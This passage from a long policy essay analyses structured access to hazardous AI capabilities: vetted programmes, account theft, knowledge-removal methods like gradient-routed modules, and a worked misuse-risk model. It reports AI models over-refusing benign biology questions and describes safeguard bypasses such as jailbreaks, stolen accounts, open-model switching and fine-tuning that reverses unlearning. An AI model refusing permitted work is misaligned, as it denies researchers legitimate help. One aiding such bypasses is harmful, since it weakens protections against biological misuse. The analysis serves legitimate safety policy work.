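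### What the hazard tests found

OpenAI classed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". The model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on five of six hazard tests. It did worse on the sixth, which covered troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI notes that it had not specifically trained the model on virology or on creating biological threats. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing, did better in those areas.

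One test asked the model to design DNA that binds strongly to particular proteins involved in switching genes on and off. OpenAI gave it 50 starting sequences for each of 11 proteins and compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program. OpenAI would have taken an 80% win rate as a sign of significant ability, but the model's rate was far lower.

These results suggest that the extra training added little hazardous ability. Vetted customers mostly get a model that has the ability GPT-5.5 already had but refuses less often. Someone who jailbroke GPT-5.5 could get much of the same help without applying for access, so the vetting protects against misuse only as well as the public model's safeguards do.

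In October OpenAI tested the next version on different tasks, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). It dropped the DNA-design test and one on protein binding, and added four others. In one of the new tests, the model predicts whether altered shells of adeno-associated virus will package properly. Another concerns how coronaviruses enter cells through the human protein ACE2. The shell test is close to the task of the shell-predicting student. A high score on it would count as evidence of danger in a hazard test, but would also give a gene-therapy laboratory a reason to buy the model.

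### Mythos, Astra and cyber access

Under Anthropic's programme, a security team approved for Claude Mythos receives the same general model as Fable's users, but with fewer restrictions, rather than a smaller model that only looks for software flaws.

OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company judged that Astra was the first of its models to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them with little human direction. OpenAI concluded that such a model needs stronger safeguards.

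Astra gives users ordinary access and refuses more of their requests if OpenAI flags them, whereas trusted access starts with a refusal and requires users to qualify for more. Flagging spares honest users an application, but it does nothing about misusers whom OpenAI hasn't noticed, and a flagged person may be able to open another account.

### Do these programmes reverse the proposal?

Under the narrow-student proposal, a developer keeps the general model private and releases specialist models to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI appear instead to have released a generalist to the public and reserved the specialist for vetted users.

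That description is right about who gets access but wrong about the models, because neither company has made its vetted model narrow. Mythos is not a specialist, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has extra training in one field but kept GPT-5.5's other abilities. Both products belong in the lower-left cell of the table above, and the lower-right cell remains largely unused.

The public generalist may also have much of the specialist's skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that general GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets tried. As with viral shells, this means restricting the specialist can achieve less.

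Researchers have good reason to use a broad model, because literature reviews, data analysis and experiment planning draw on many subjects, and a scientist can't say in advance which ones a project will need. A narrow student is a better fit for a task that a laboratory repeats thousands of times, such as scoring shell designs. For those tasks, a developer could still vet users but give them only the narrow student, which would limit misuse if the vetting fails.

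### Stolen and shared accounts

Vetting a researcher doesn't prevent other people from using the account. The researcher may lend the password to a colleague, or someone may steal it. OpenAI forbids Rosalind customers from sharing credentials or giving outsiders access through their own products.

Administrators can also leave someone with access by mistake. OpenAI warns them that switching GPT-Rosalind off in one role doesn't remove access if the user has another role that allows it. Anthropic has found that state actors also get around access controls deliberately.

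If a programme has $N$ accounts, and each has a chance $q$ of falling into the wrong hands in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If 1,000 accounts each carry an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of failure per year, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 63%. With 5,000 accounts it is over 99%. The real risks are unknown and probably not independent, since one careless customer can expose many accounts. But any programme large enough to satisfy most legitimate researchers is likely to have failures.

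The developer can then try to limit the damage from each one. Suppose a compromised account gives a misuser an average uplift of $u$. The expected harm per year is roughly proportional to

$$N \times q \times u$$

Better checks and security reduce $q$. Narrowing reduces $u$, because someone who steals access to a shell predictor gets one kind of prediction instead of the lightly restricted general model they would get by stealing access to Mythos. Request limits also reduce $u$ if the misuser needs many answers. Reducing $N$ works too, but it shuts out legitimate users.

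Prompt monitoring helps detect stolen accounts because a thief will often use an account differently from its owner. Monitoring is easier with a narrow student, since a laboratory that normally scores a few hundred shell designs a week would stand out if it scored fifty thousand. Research with a general model varies more, so unusual activity is harder to spot. Monitoring is least likely to catch an approved insider whose harmful project looks like their normal work.

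### Legitimate researchers who are shut out

Any check strict enough to exclude misusers will also exclude some honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them misusers, and the developer rejects nine of the ten along with 5% of the others. The developer has then turned away about 500 honest applicants and still admitted one misuser. Tightening the rules to catch the last misuser could exclude hundreds more honest applicants.

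bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, gives an example of what rejected users do next. Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked how a soap-like substance, saponin, helps to remove human cells from clinical samples before DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answered the same question. Quick gave the best answers from two of them 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of the 85% answers cost five cents.

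The comparison used one question and one grader, which is too little to rank the models. But it shows that a refusal may have no safety benefit when an equally good answer is available elsewhere. The researcher loses a few minutes switching models, and a misuser could make the same switch to a model whose developer may never see the request. Developers should therefore reserve vetting for help that open models can't give, and repeat the comparison as those models improve.

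A trusted access programme can remedy refusals like this one if the researcher is eligible. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only US universities can apply. Quick's university is in England, so his laboratory would need an institutional agreement instead. The biodefence programme accepts qualified applicants from any country, but only for defensive projects.

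Because some certificates don't exist everywhere, Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get one. Manual approval is reasonable but slow, and it relies on reviewers who can judge an unfamiliar institution. A developer could also offer a narrow student model, with limited output and a low request quota, to applicants it can't fully verify. A small university might then be able to score its shell designs without first proving that it can be trusted with all the knowledge in a general model.

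Researchers also need predictable access. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models it tracked between early October and early November were stable, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign biology prompts to about 57%. Laboratories can't easily plan a project around a tool that may refuse their questions next week. A credential that reliably gives researchers access to a subject would solve much of that problem.

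### Records that link names to questions

Credential checks link users' real identities to their questions. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Leaked questions could reveal which disease a drug company is working on, and a government could demand a list of everyone who has asked about a particular pathogen.

He recommends clear privacy rules and tools that summarise usage without exposing individual conversations. These summaries are enough for studying how people use a model, but an investigator who suspects misuse will eventually need to read the requests. The developer can keep identity records separate from conversations and join them only when a classifier flags possible misuse. It could also have the customer verify its own staff and send only a stable code for each user, though it would then depend on that customer in an investigation.

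OpenAI's data terms vary by contract. The company doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically include zero data retention, and academic laboratories don't automatically get the enterprise protections. Zero retention would protect a laboratory's secrets but remove the records needed to detect slow misuse. A developer therefore has more reason to offer zero retention for a narrow student than for GPT-Rosalind.

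### Governments as gatekeepers

In June 2026 the US government influenced who could use two companies' models. Its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that, at the government's request, the company limited the launch to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The limited preview lasted about two weeks, until the models became generally available on 9 July.

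In the Fable case, if Anthropic had already known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving those the order allowed. But verification may also make a government more willing to restrict a model, because officials can then exclude selected groups without cutting off everyone. A system built to keep out people who want to make weapons can just as easily exclude foreign researchers or a government's critics.

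Shevlane anticipated the related objection that structured access gives developers too much power. His main reply is that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets which capabilities. He also disputes that releasing a model openly would share power evenly. Open release lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it. Some tools also mostly help people who already have authority, even when anyone can buy them. Handcuffs, for example, are more useful to the police than to other buyers.

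That answers the worry about companies better than the worry about governments. If the state sets the rules, people need a way to challenge its decisions too. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to a body outside both the company and the government would help. Shevlane also suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers, with experts making consistent decisions about access. A small developer could then avoid the expense of vetting users for a single hazardous student model, and a researcher might have to prove their credentials only once. But the same accounts would give access to many hazardous models, so the platform would need better security than any one developer has.

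## Giving users different capabilities from one model

Narrow students are a poor fit for research that crosses several restricted subjects. A developer could instead train one broad model that stores its knowledge of each hazardous subject in a separate part of the network, and switch those parts on only for users with permission. A vetted virology laboratory and a payroll firm would then use the same model but have access to different capabilities.

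Wybitul had considered this design, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests it in models with up to five billion parameters. The method is called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

### One core and several small modules

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of neurons called an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a core that runs on every request, and adds a much smaller block, or module, for each hazardous subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers that enters the block, the output is

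$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 when a part is on and 0 when it is off. The core is always on, so $m_1$ is always 1.

Switching off a module would achieve little if its subject had also spread through the core, as it would in ordinary training. GRAM limits this with gradient routing. A gradient is the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the model's error, and the training program applies it only to certain parts of the network, depending on the text:

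| Text in the batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and sometimes one random module | Every part that ran |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core only some of the time |

In the main experiment, a random module was active for a fifth of the general batches, which trains the core to work with or without modules. The core and the rest of the shared network learned from about half of the specialist batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a stricter version that freezes the general parameters whenever the model trains on virology.

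After training, the developer can turn off a module by setting its $m_i$ to 0 or deleting its parameters from the file. One of the test models, trained on children's stories, had a module for stories about aliens. It was given an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a whirring noise before dawn. With the module on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in his yard. With the module off, it wrote a coherent story in which Samuel found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

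### The compute ratio

To measure how much of a subject a model has lost, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, at many points during training. They then find the point at which the baseline was as good as the model they are testing. If $L(s)$ is the baseline's loss after $s$ training steps and $L^{-1}$ converts a loss back into steps, the compute ratio is

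$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\ell_{\text{model}}$ and $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ are the two models' final losses on the subject. A ratio of 1 matches the baseline. For a removed subject, lower is better.

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology falls in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$ and ends at 2.40, while the model without its virology module has a loss of 2.55. Then

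$$\text{CR} = \left(\frac{2.40}{2.55}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 0.55$$

so the model predicts virology text about as well as the baseline did 55% of the way through training. This doesn't mean that it has lost 45% of its virology. Its loss is only about 6% higher, because late training improves a model slowly and a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of computing.

To get good removal, a developer has to limit how much the core learns from specialist text and accept a slightly worse general model. In the children's stories experiments, when the core never learned from specialist batches, the average ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it learned from all of them, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89.

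### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The most realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues added about 40 million tokens for each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. They tested five profiles, one with the core alone and four with one module each switched on.

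They compared GRAM with three other ways to produce the same profiles. Data filtering trains a separate model for each profile. The adapter method trains one model on general data only, freezes it, and uses LoRA to add a small set of parameters for each subject. The unlearning method applies maximum entropy, which Lee's team also tried, to a model trained on everything.

| Method | General text | Permitted subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after further training | Training cost |
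|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5 runs |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 run |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | Same as 1 run |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | Same as 1 run |

Unlearning gave the lowest score on removed subjects, but further training reversed nearly all of the drop, so unlearning had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. GRAM came close to filtering on both measures. The adapters did slightly better than GRAM at removal, both before and after further training, perhaps because their shared network had never seen the specialist data.

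The further training was a mild attack. It used about half a million tokens per subject, repeated up to 200 times, whereas EleutherAI attacked its filtered models with 300 million tokens.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The adapters showed a similar pattern, so the cause is probably the subjects rather than GRAM. A model learns a lot about computer security from general code and papers, but very little about Lisp. A developer worried mainly about cyberattacks would get much less from deleting a module than the average of 0.54 suggests.

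### Training with half the labels missing

Gradient routing requires labels for hazardous text, and a real developer will miss some of it. To test this, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters treated unlabelled text as general, so their shared networks learned from the hazardous text in it. GRAM switched on the core and all the modules for unlabelled text and trained them all on it.

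When every module was then deleted, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Further training raised GRAM's ratio to 0.76 and barely changed the other two, so GRAM's advantage remained but was much smaller.

This is probably because a module that already specialises in virology learns most of what an unlabelled virology paper contains. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using an earlier form of gradient routing. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, tried to confine the Spanish to removable parameters, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted those parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage shrank as they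 increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Both experiments removed labels at random. A real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as repeatedly missing hazardous passages in veterinary papers. If the labelled examples include nothing similar, the module may absorb those passages less effectively.

### Larger models and more profiles

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 for the smallest model to 0.42 for the largest. When measured after further training, the ratio fell from 1.09 to 0.45 over the same range of sizes. Filtering scored almost the same as GRAM at 5 billion parameters.

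Part of this improvement comes from the design of the test. The attack always used about half a million tokens per subject, while the original training data grew with the model. The attack data was roughly a fifth of the smallest baseline's training data on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest's. The ratio for each model is also relative to a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and uplift depends on absolute ability.

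The financial argument is stronger. If one training run costs $C$, then $N$ filtered models cost $N \times C$, whereas GRAM costs about $C$ however many profiles the developer serves. With five profiles, GRAM therefore costs about a fifth as much. Four modules can form 16 combinations, so a developer that needed them all would spend about a sixteenth as much.

This works only if modules can run together, and GRAM was never trained with several modules on at once. With all four on, its virology ratio was 0.95, close to the 0.99 it reached with only the virology module on, although its ratio for general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90. When adapters were combined, their virology ratio fell further, from 0.95 to 0.78. GRAM would therefore be the better choice for a researcher who needs virology and programming together.

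Switches can also control knowledge from individual documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own switch in a model with a billion parameters. Each layer has 500 neurons that all articles share and 8,000 others, from which each article uses a pseudo-random set of 100. Switching off an article's set removed most facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere.

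A switch that removes what a model learned from a single document is useful for a copyright claim but less so for misuse, because knowledge of how to grow a virus is spread over thousands of documents. A developer would have to give all of them the same switch. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the Harry Potter books. Retraining reversed ordinary unlearning in under ten steps, but it did not reverse their removal.

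### Adding modules to a finished model

GRAM has to be part of training from the start, so developers can't add it to an existing model. Anthropic hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues did not test it at frontier scale or after instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured only loss, and a model that predicts virology papers badly might still give useful advice about a failing cell culture.

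A method published in October addresses some of these gaps. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) modified three finished models with 26 billion parameters or more. Each layer of these models is divided into many small blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router chose unusually often for hazardous text. They then trained the new experts on hazardous text and the old ones on general text, expecting the old experts' hazardous knowledge to fade. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used RMU, one of the unlearning methods Lee's team tried, to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

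Their results for one model, Qwen3.5, on the biology questions in WMDP show what each step contributed. Guessing would score 25%.

| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% |
| Instruction training with the new experts reattached, then deletion | 42.8% |
| Instruction training without the new experts | 63.0% |
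| Cleanup of the original model only, then instruction training | 78.8% |

Deleting the new experts left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU removed much of what remained. The removal survived instruction training fairly well if the new experts were attached during it, because they absorbed most of what the model relearned. Without them, the score nearly doubled, even though the training data left out the life sciences. An outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have the deleted experts, so training it would probably raise the score in a similar way. The method therefore suits a developer that keeps the model files private better than one that publishes them.

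The three models also got worse at useful biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the models' scores. Because of the entanglement problem, a public version without hazardous biology is also a worse assistant for medical students.

### Removable modules or separate students

A modular model is better than a set of student models for people whose work crosses subjects. Its core can still write, program and explain statistics when every hazardous module is off. But those general skills also help someone who wants to misuse the model and can supply the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that models with knowledge removed could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, as EleutherAI's filtered models could.

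A commenter on Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models can work out what is missing for themselves. One reply was that the developer of a closed model could still monitor what users paste in. That is reasonable, but monitoring again relies on a classifier, whereas a student model that returns only a date and a total can do little with a pasted virology paper.

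Whether a modular model or a set of student models is cheaper depends on what the developer wants to add. Combining existing modules in a new way costs almost nothing, but adding a new hazardous subject may require retraining the whole modular model. Adding a student requires one small training run, plus testing and maintenance. Students may also be cheaper to run for many unrelated business tasks, such as processing invoices, because a modular model uses its large core for every task.

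The greatest weakness of a modular model is that changing one setting may unlock the hazardous knowledge. A jailbreak shouldn't be able to change that setting if the software takes permissions from the user's account and ignores the prompt. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, tested such a switch with users who impersonated administrators, sent malformed permissions or shared a batch with authorised users. No restricted expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access.

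That result assumes the attacker can't alter the permission system, the model's files or the computer running them. A faulty software update could still turn on the virology module for everyone, and the module would work almost as well as if nobody had restricted it. If a similar fault sent users to the wrong student, they would get one unexpected skill. That could be serious if the student finds software flaws, but it wouldn't give them access to a whole field.

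Theft follows the same pattern. Someone who steals the full modular model gets the core and every module, and can switch them all on, while someone who steals a student gets only that student. A developer with students also has a dangerous general teacher to protect, but can keep it off the servers that handle public requests. A modular developer can get similar protection by deleting the hazardous modules from its public copies and running the full version elsewhere for vetted users. This requires two deployments, but the developer still pays for only one large training run.

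Modules make it easy to audit which parts of the network ran, because software can record them. Huang and Singh checked their logs against independent counters, and the two matched exactly. When they put a similar switch on an adapter, the counters recorded 1,225 calls to parts of it that should have been off. An auditor should therefore check which parts ran as well as what the settings permit.

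These records don't show what the core can do by itself. Huang and Singh explicitly do not claim that their public model lacks the restricted skill, and the ratio of 0.76 for cybersecurity shows how much can remain. An auditor has to test the core like any other general model. A narrow student with a fixed output format takes far less work to check.

A developer could also combine the two approaches by switching off the hazardous modules and using the core as the teacher for the student models. The students would then learn from a model with less knowledge of the hazardous subjects, and the developer wouldn't need to apply unlearning first. None of these papers tested this combination, but doing so would take little extra work for anyone who already had a modular model.

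## Comparing the release options on one worked example

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a suite of narrow students with a guarded general assistant. A developer can still make a rough one with a simple model and invented numbers, if only to find out which measurements would change the decision. Suppose the developer has four options:

- A guarded general assistant.
- A suite of narrow students that anyone may use.
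- A general assistant with the same safeguards, from which the developer has also removed hazardous knowledge.
- The suite of students, plus dual-use specialists for vetted users.

### Expected harm per attempt

For each option, the expected added harm in a year is

$$H = N \times p \times u$$

where $N$ is the number of serious attempts to cause harm, $p$ is the chance that an attempt gets the wanted answer out of the model, and $u$ is the uplift from that answer, in percentage points added to the attempt's chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk in much the same way. They multiply how often people start an attack by the chance that it runs its full course and the damage it does. The simpler version here leaves out damage, which assumes that a successful attack is equally bad whichever model helped.

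Suppose the guarded assistant provides the answer in 2% of attempts, and the answer raises the chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points. Each attempt then adds $0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$ to the expected number of successful attacks, or two per 1,000 attempts. The students have weaker safeguards, so suppose a misuser gets an answer half the time, but it raises the chance by only 0.2 percentage points. Each attempt then adds $0.5 \times 0.002 = 0.001$, or one per 1,000. The 0.2 points must cover all the students together, because people can combine their answers.

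| Option | Chance of getting the answer | Uplift | Added successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded assistant | 2% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Narrow students | 50% | 0.2 points | 1.0 |
| Guarded assistant with hazardous knowledge removed | 2% | 3 points | 0.6 |
| Narrow students plus vetted specialists | 50% for the students, 1% for the specialists | 0.2 points and 5 points | 1.5 |

These numbers are illustrative. The third option does well because the effects of removing the knowledge and keeping the safeguards multiply. If the developer removed the knowledge but dropped the safeguards, so that misusers got an answer half the time, the score would be 15 per 1,000, far worse than the ordinary guarded assistant's. A general model that can still reason about text a user supplies probably needs its classifiers.

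In the fourth option, the 1% is the chance that a serious misuser gets hold of a vetted account. If vetted users got a lightly restricted general model worth 10 points instead of a specialist worth 5, the total would rise to 2.0 and the suite's advantage would disappear. But companies that sell a guarded assistant tend to run a vetted-access programme too, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Adding one to the first option would bring its score to 3.0, so a fair comparison has to include vetted access for both the suite and the assistant, or for neither.

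### When the ranking flips

The students' advantage depends heavily on their uplift of 0.2 points. If their uplift is instead 1 point, they score $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$, which is two and a half times as bad as the guarded assistant.

To find the break-even point, write $S$ for the students and $G$ for the guarded assistant. The students are safer when

$$N p_S u_S < N p_G u_G \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_S < \frac{p_G}{p_S}\,u_G = \frac{0.02}{0.5} \times 10 = 0.4 \text{ points}$$

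So students that misusers can query freely are safer than the assistant only if they give less than one twenty-fifth of its uplift. Students with 1 point of uplift would still be safer if the developer used output limits and monitoring to keep $p_S$ below 20%.

The assistant's 2% is an average over people with very different amounts of patience. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats safeguards as a delay instead. If a person needs $r$ requests and would make $Q$ of them a day on an unguarded model, then

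$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where these $p$s are the chances that the whole attempt succeeds after a given time, and $E(r)$ is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Someone who needs 200 requests at 10 a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If evasion takes another 30 days, the same chance of success arrives on day 50, and many people will have given up by then. A student with no safeguards adds no such delay, so its safety depends on what it doesn't know.

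The assistant's figure can also change overnight. Suppose a universal jailbreak works for one month of the year, and every attempt in that month gets its answer. The average chance over the year is then

$$\frac{11 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1}{12} \approx 0.10$$

The assistant's score rises to about 10 per 1,000, and the break-even uplift for the students rises to about 2 points, so students with 1 point of uplift would again be the safer option. This calculation exaggerates the danger if an attempt takes several months, because the developer may fix the jailbreak before anyone finishes. In the safety case's simulation, risk took three months to pass the chosen threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, and the developer had committed to responding within one month. But the simulation used made-up inputs, and the safety case describes its calculation as a toy model.

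### Uplift is the hardest input to measure

A developer can estimate $p$ by paying skilled people to attack the model. Estimating $u$ requires a trial in which people attempt a difficult task, and the best available trial gives an imprecise estimate.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the 6.6%, that range extends from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 11. The trial's results are therefore consistent with both an uplift of 10 points and no uplift.

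Narrow students would be much harder to test in this way, because the developer has to know whether their uplift is above or below 0.4 points. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 60,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so nobody is going to run one.

The developer can get more from a small trial by counting partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned, they also pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Their models ran without safety classifiers, so the result concerns $u$ for an unguarded assistant rather than the product $p \times u$.

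Computer-based tasks are another way to get more data. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight such benchmarks with 57 novices and gave the coding and agentic tasks only to those who could program. Tests like these could rank the four options, but they leave out the manual work that many beginners fail at.

The number of attempts, $N$, is at least as uncertain as the uplift. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine security experts estimated how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than about the chance of success. But $N$ cancels from both sides of the break-even condition, so a developer can compare two options without knowing $N$.

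It cancels only if both options attract the same number of attempts, and they may not. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assumes that AI able to coach people through laboratory work and attack planning would double the share of science graduates who try to make a virus, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year. If a general assistant attracts twice as many attempts as a suite of student models that translate and read invoices, the suite's break-even uplift doubles to 0.8 points.

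### What users lose

A suite of students can only serve requests that somebody planned for. Suppose a patient has a discharge letter in Portuguese and wants to know what it says, whether the new tablets are safe to take with the old ones, and how to ask the hospital for a later appointment. The translation student can handle the first request, but a general assistant can handle all three in one conversation. The developer would probably never have thought to build a student for that combination.

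How much demand goes unmet depends on how varied the requests are. Suppose users want 10,000 different tasks, and the $k$th most common task is $1/k$ times as common as the first. If the developer builds students for the $n$ most common ones, they cover

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10{,}000}}$$

of all requests. Fifty students cover 46%, 200 cover 60% and 500 cover 69%. Each further student adds less than the one before it, but needs about as much work.

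That work continues after release. The developer has to update each student when the task or the teacher changes, repeat its safety tests, answer its customers and keep it running even when few people use it. If each student takes one person one week every quarter, 200 students take 800 person-weeks a year, or about 17 full-time staff. The upkeep would be minor for a company with five students for five large customers, but a heavy load for anyone trying to replace a general assistant.

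The guarded assistant fails a different group of users. Its safeguards interrupt relatively few sessions (under 5% for Fable 5 at launch), but they disproportionately affect biologists and security professionals. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in older models, where Claude Opus 4's classifiers made it refuse biology requests much more often than the others. Some refusals across the models tested were clear mistakes.

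Developers can reduce this loss without having the assistant answer every request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training a model to judge whether its answer is safe, instead of deciding from the request alone whether to refuse. The model then helps as far as it safely can, for example by explaining the general principle but leaving out the working details. The paper reports that this makes models more helpful and their mistakes less severe. In the simple model, less severe mistakes mean a lower $u$ whenever the safeguards fail, so this training could improve the assistant on both sides of the comparison.

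Removing hazardous knowledge also makes the model worse at neighbouring subjects, and a researcher with a good reason to ask can't get the answer by proving who they are. Offering several versions with different knowledge would help, but five separately filtered models cost about five times as much to train as one modular model. Vetted specialist models help researchers who need one of the skills on offer, but they don't help the patient with the letter.

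### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to put the two sides together. They point out that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones, and call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They measure it as the product of two ratios:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average benefit of a use}}$$

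$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

The first ratio is the total harm a model does divided by its total benefit. The second is the percentage by which a restriction reduces the harm, divided by the percentage by which it reduces the benefit. If harm and benefit are measured in the same units, the product of the two ratios is the harm avoided for each unit of benefit lost, and the restriction is worthwhile when that product is above 1.

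Suppose the developer starts with the guarded assistant and considers switching to each of the other options. The reductions in harm come from the earlier table. The reductions in benefit are again illustrative, based on 200 student models meeting 60% of the demand.

| Switch from the guarded assistant to | Fall in harm | Fall in benefit | Targetedness Ratio | Worthwhile if the Value Ratio is above |
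|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow students | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Guarded assistant with hazardous knowledge removed | 70% | 5% | 14 | 0.07 |
| Narrow students plus vetted specialists | 25% | 35% | 0.71 | 1.40 |

Switching to students is worthwhile only if the guarded assistant does at least 80% as much harm as good. If it were that harmful, the developer should probably question whether to release it at all. The threshold is this high because the assistant's safeguards already remove most of the harm, so switching to students prevents little more and still loses a lot of useful work.

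The result is very different for a developer whose customers want the same few tasks. If five student models meet 98% of their demand, the benefit falls by 2%, the Targetedness Ratio is 25 and the required Value Ratio drops to 0.04. Adding a vetted specialist for one group of laboratories could then also be worthwhile, since the rest of the suite already serves nearly everyone else.

With the numbers in the table, removing the knowledge and keeping the safeguards beats both versions of the suite at any Value Ratio. But the 3 points of uplift used for that option are a guess, and nobody has published evidence that removal works this well in a frontier model. If removal lowered the uplift only from 10 points to 9, harm would fall by 10% and the required Value Ratio would rise to 0.5.

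Righetti's estimates give some idea of the real Value Ratio for one danger, an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. If AI let another 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The expected harm would be 12,000 more deaths a year, or about 100 billion dollars. If safeguards prevented all but 2% of that harm, about 2 billion dollars a year would remain. Switching to student models would then be worthwhile only if the assistant's benefit to everyone else was below 2.5 billion dollars a year.

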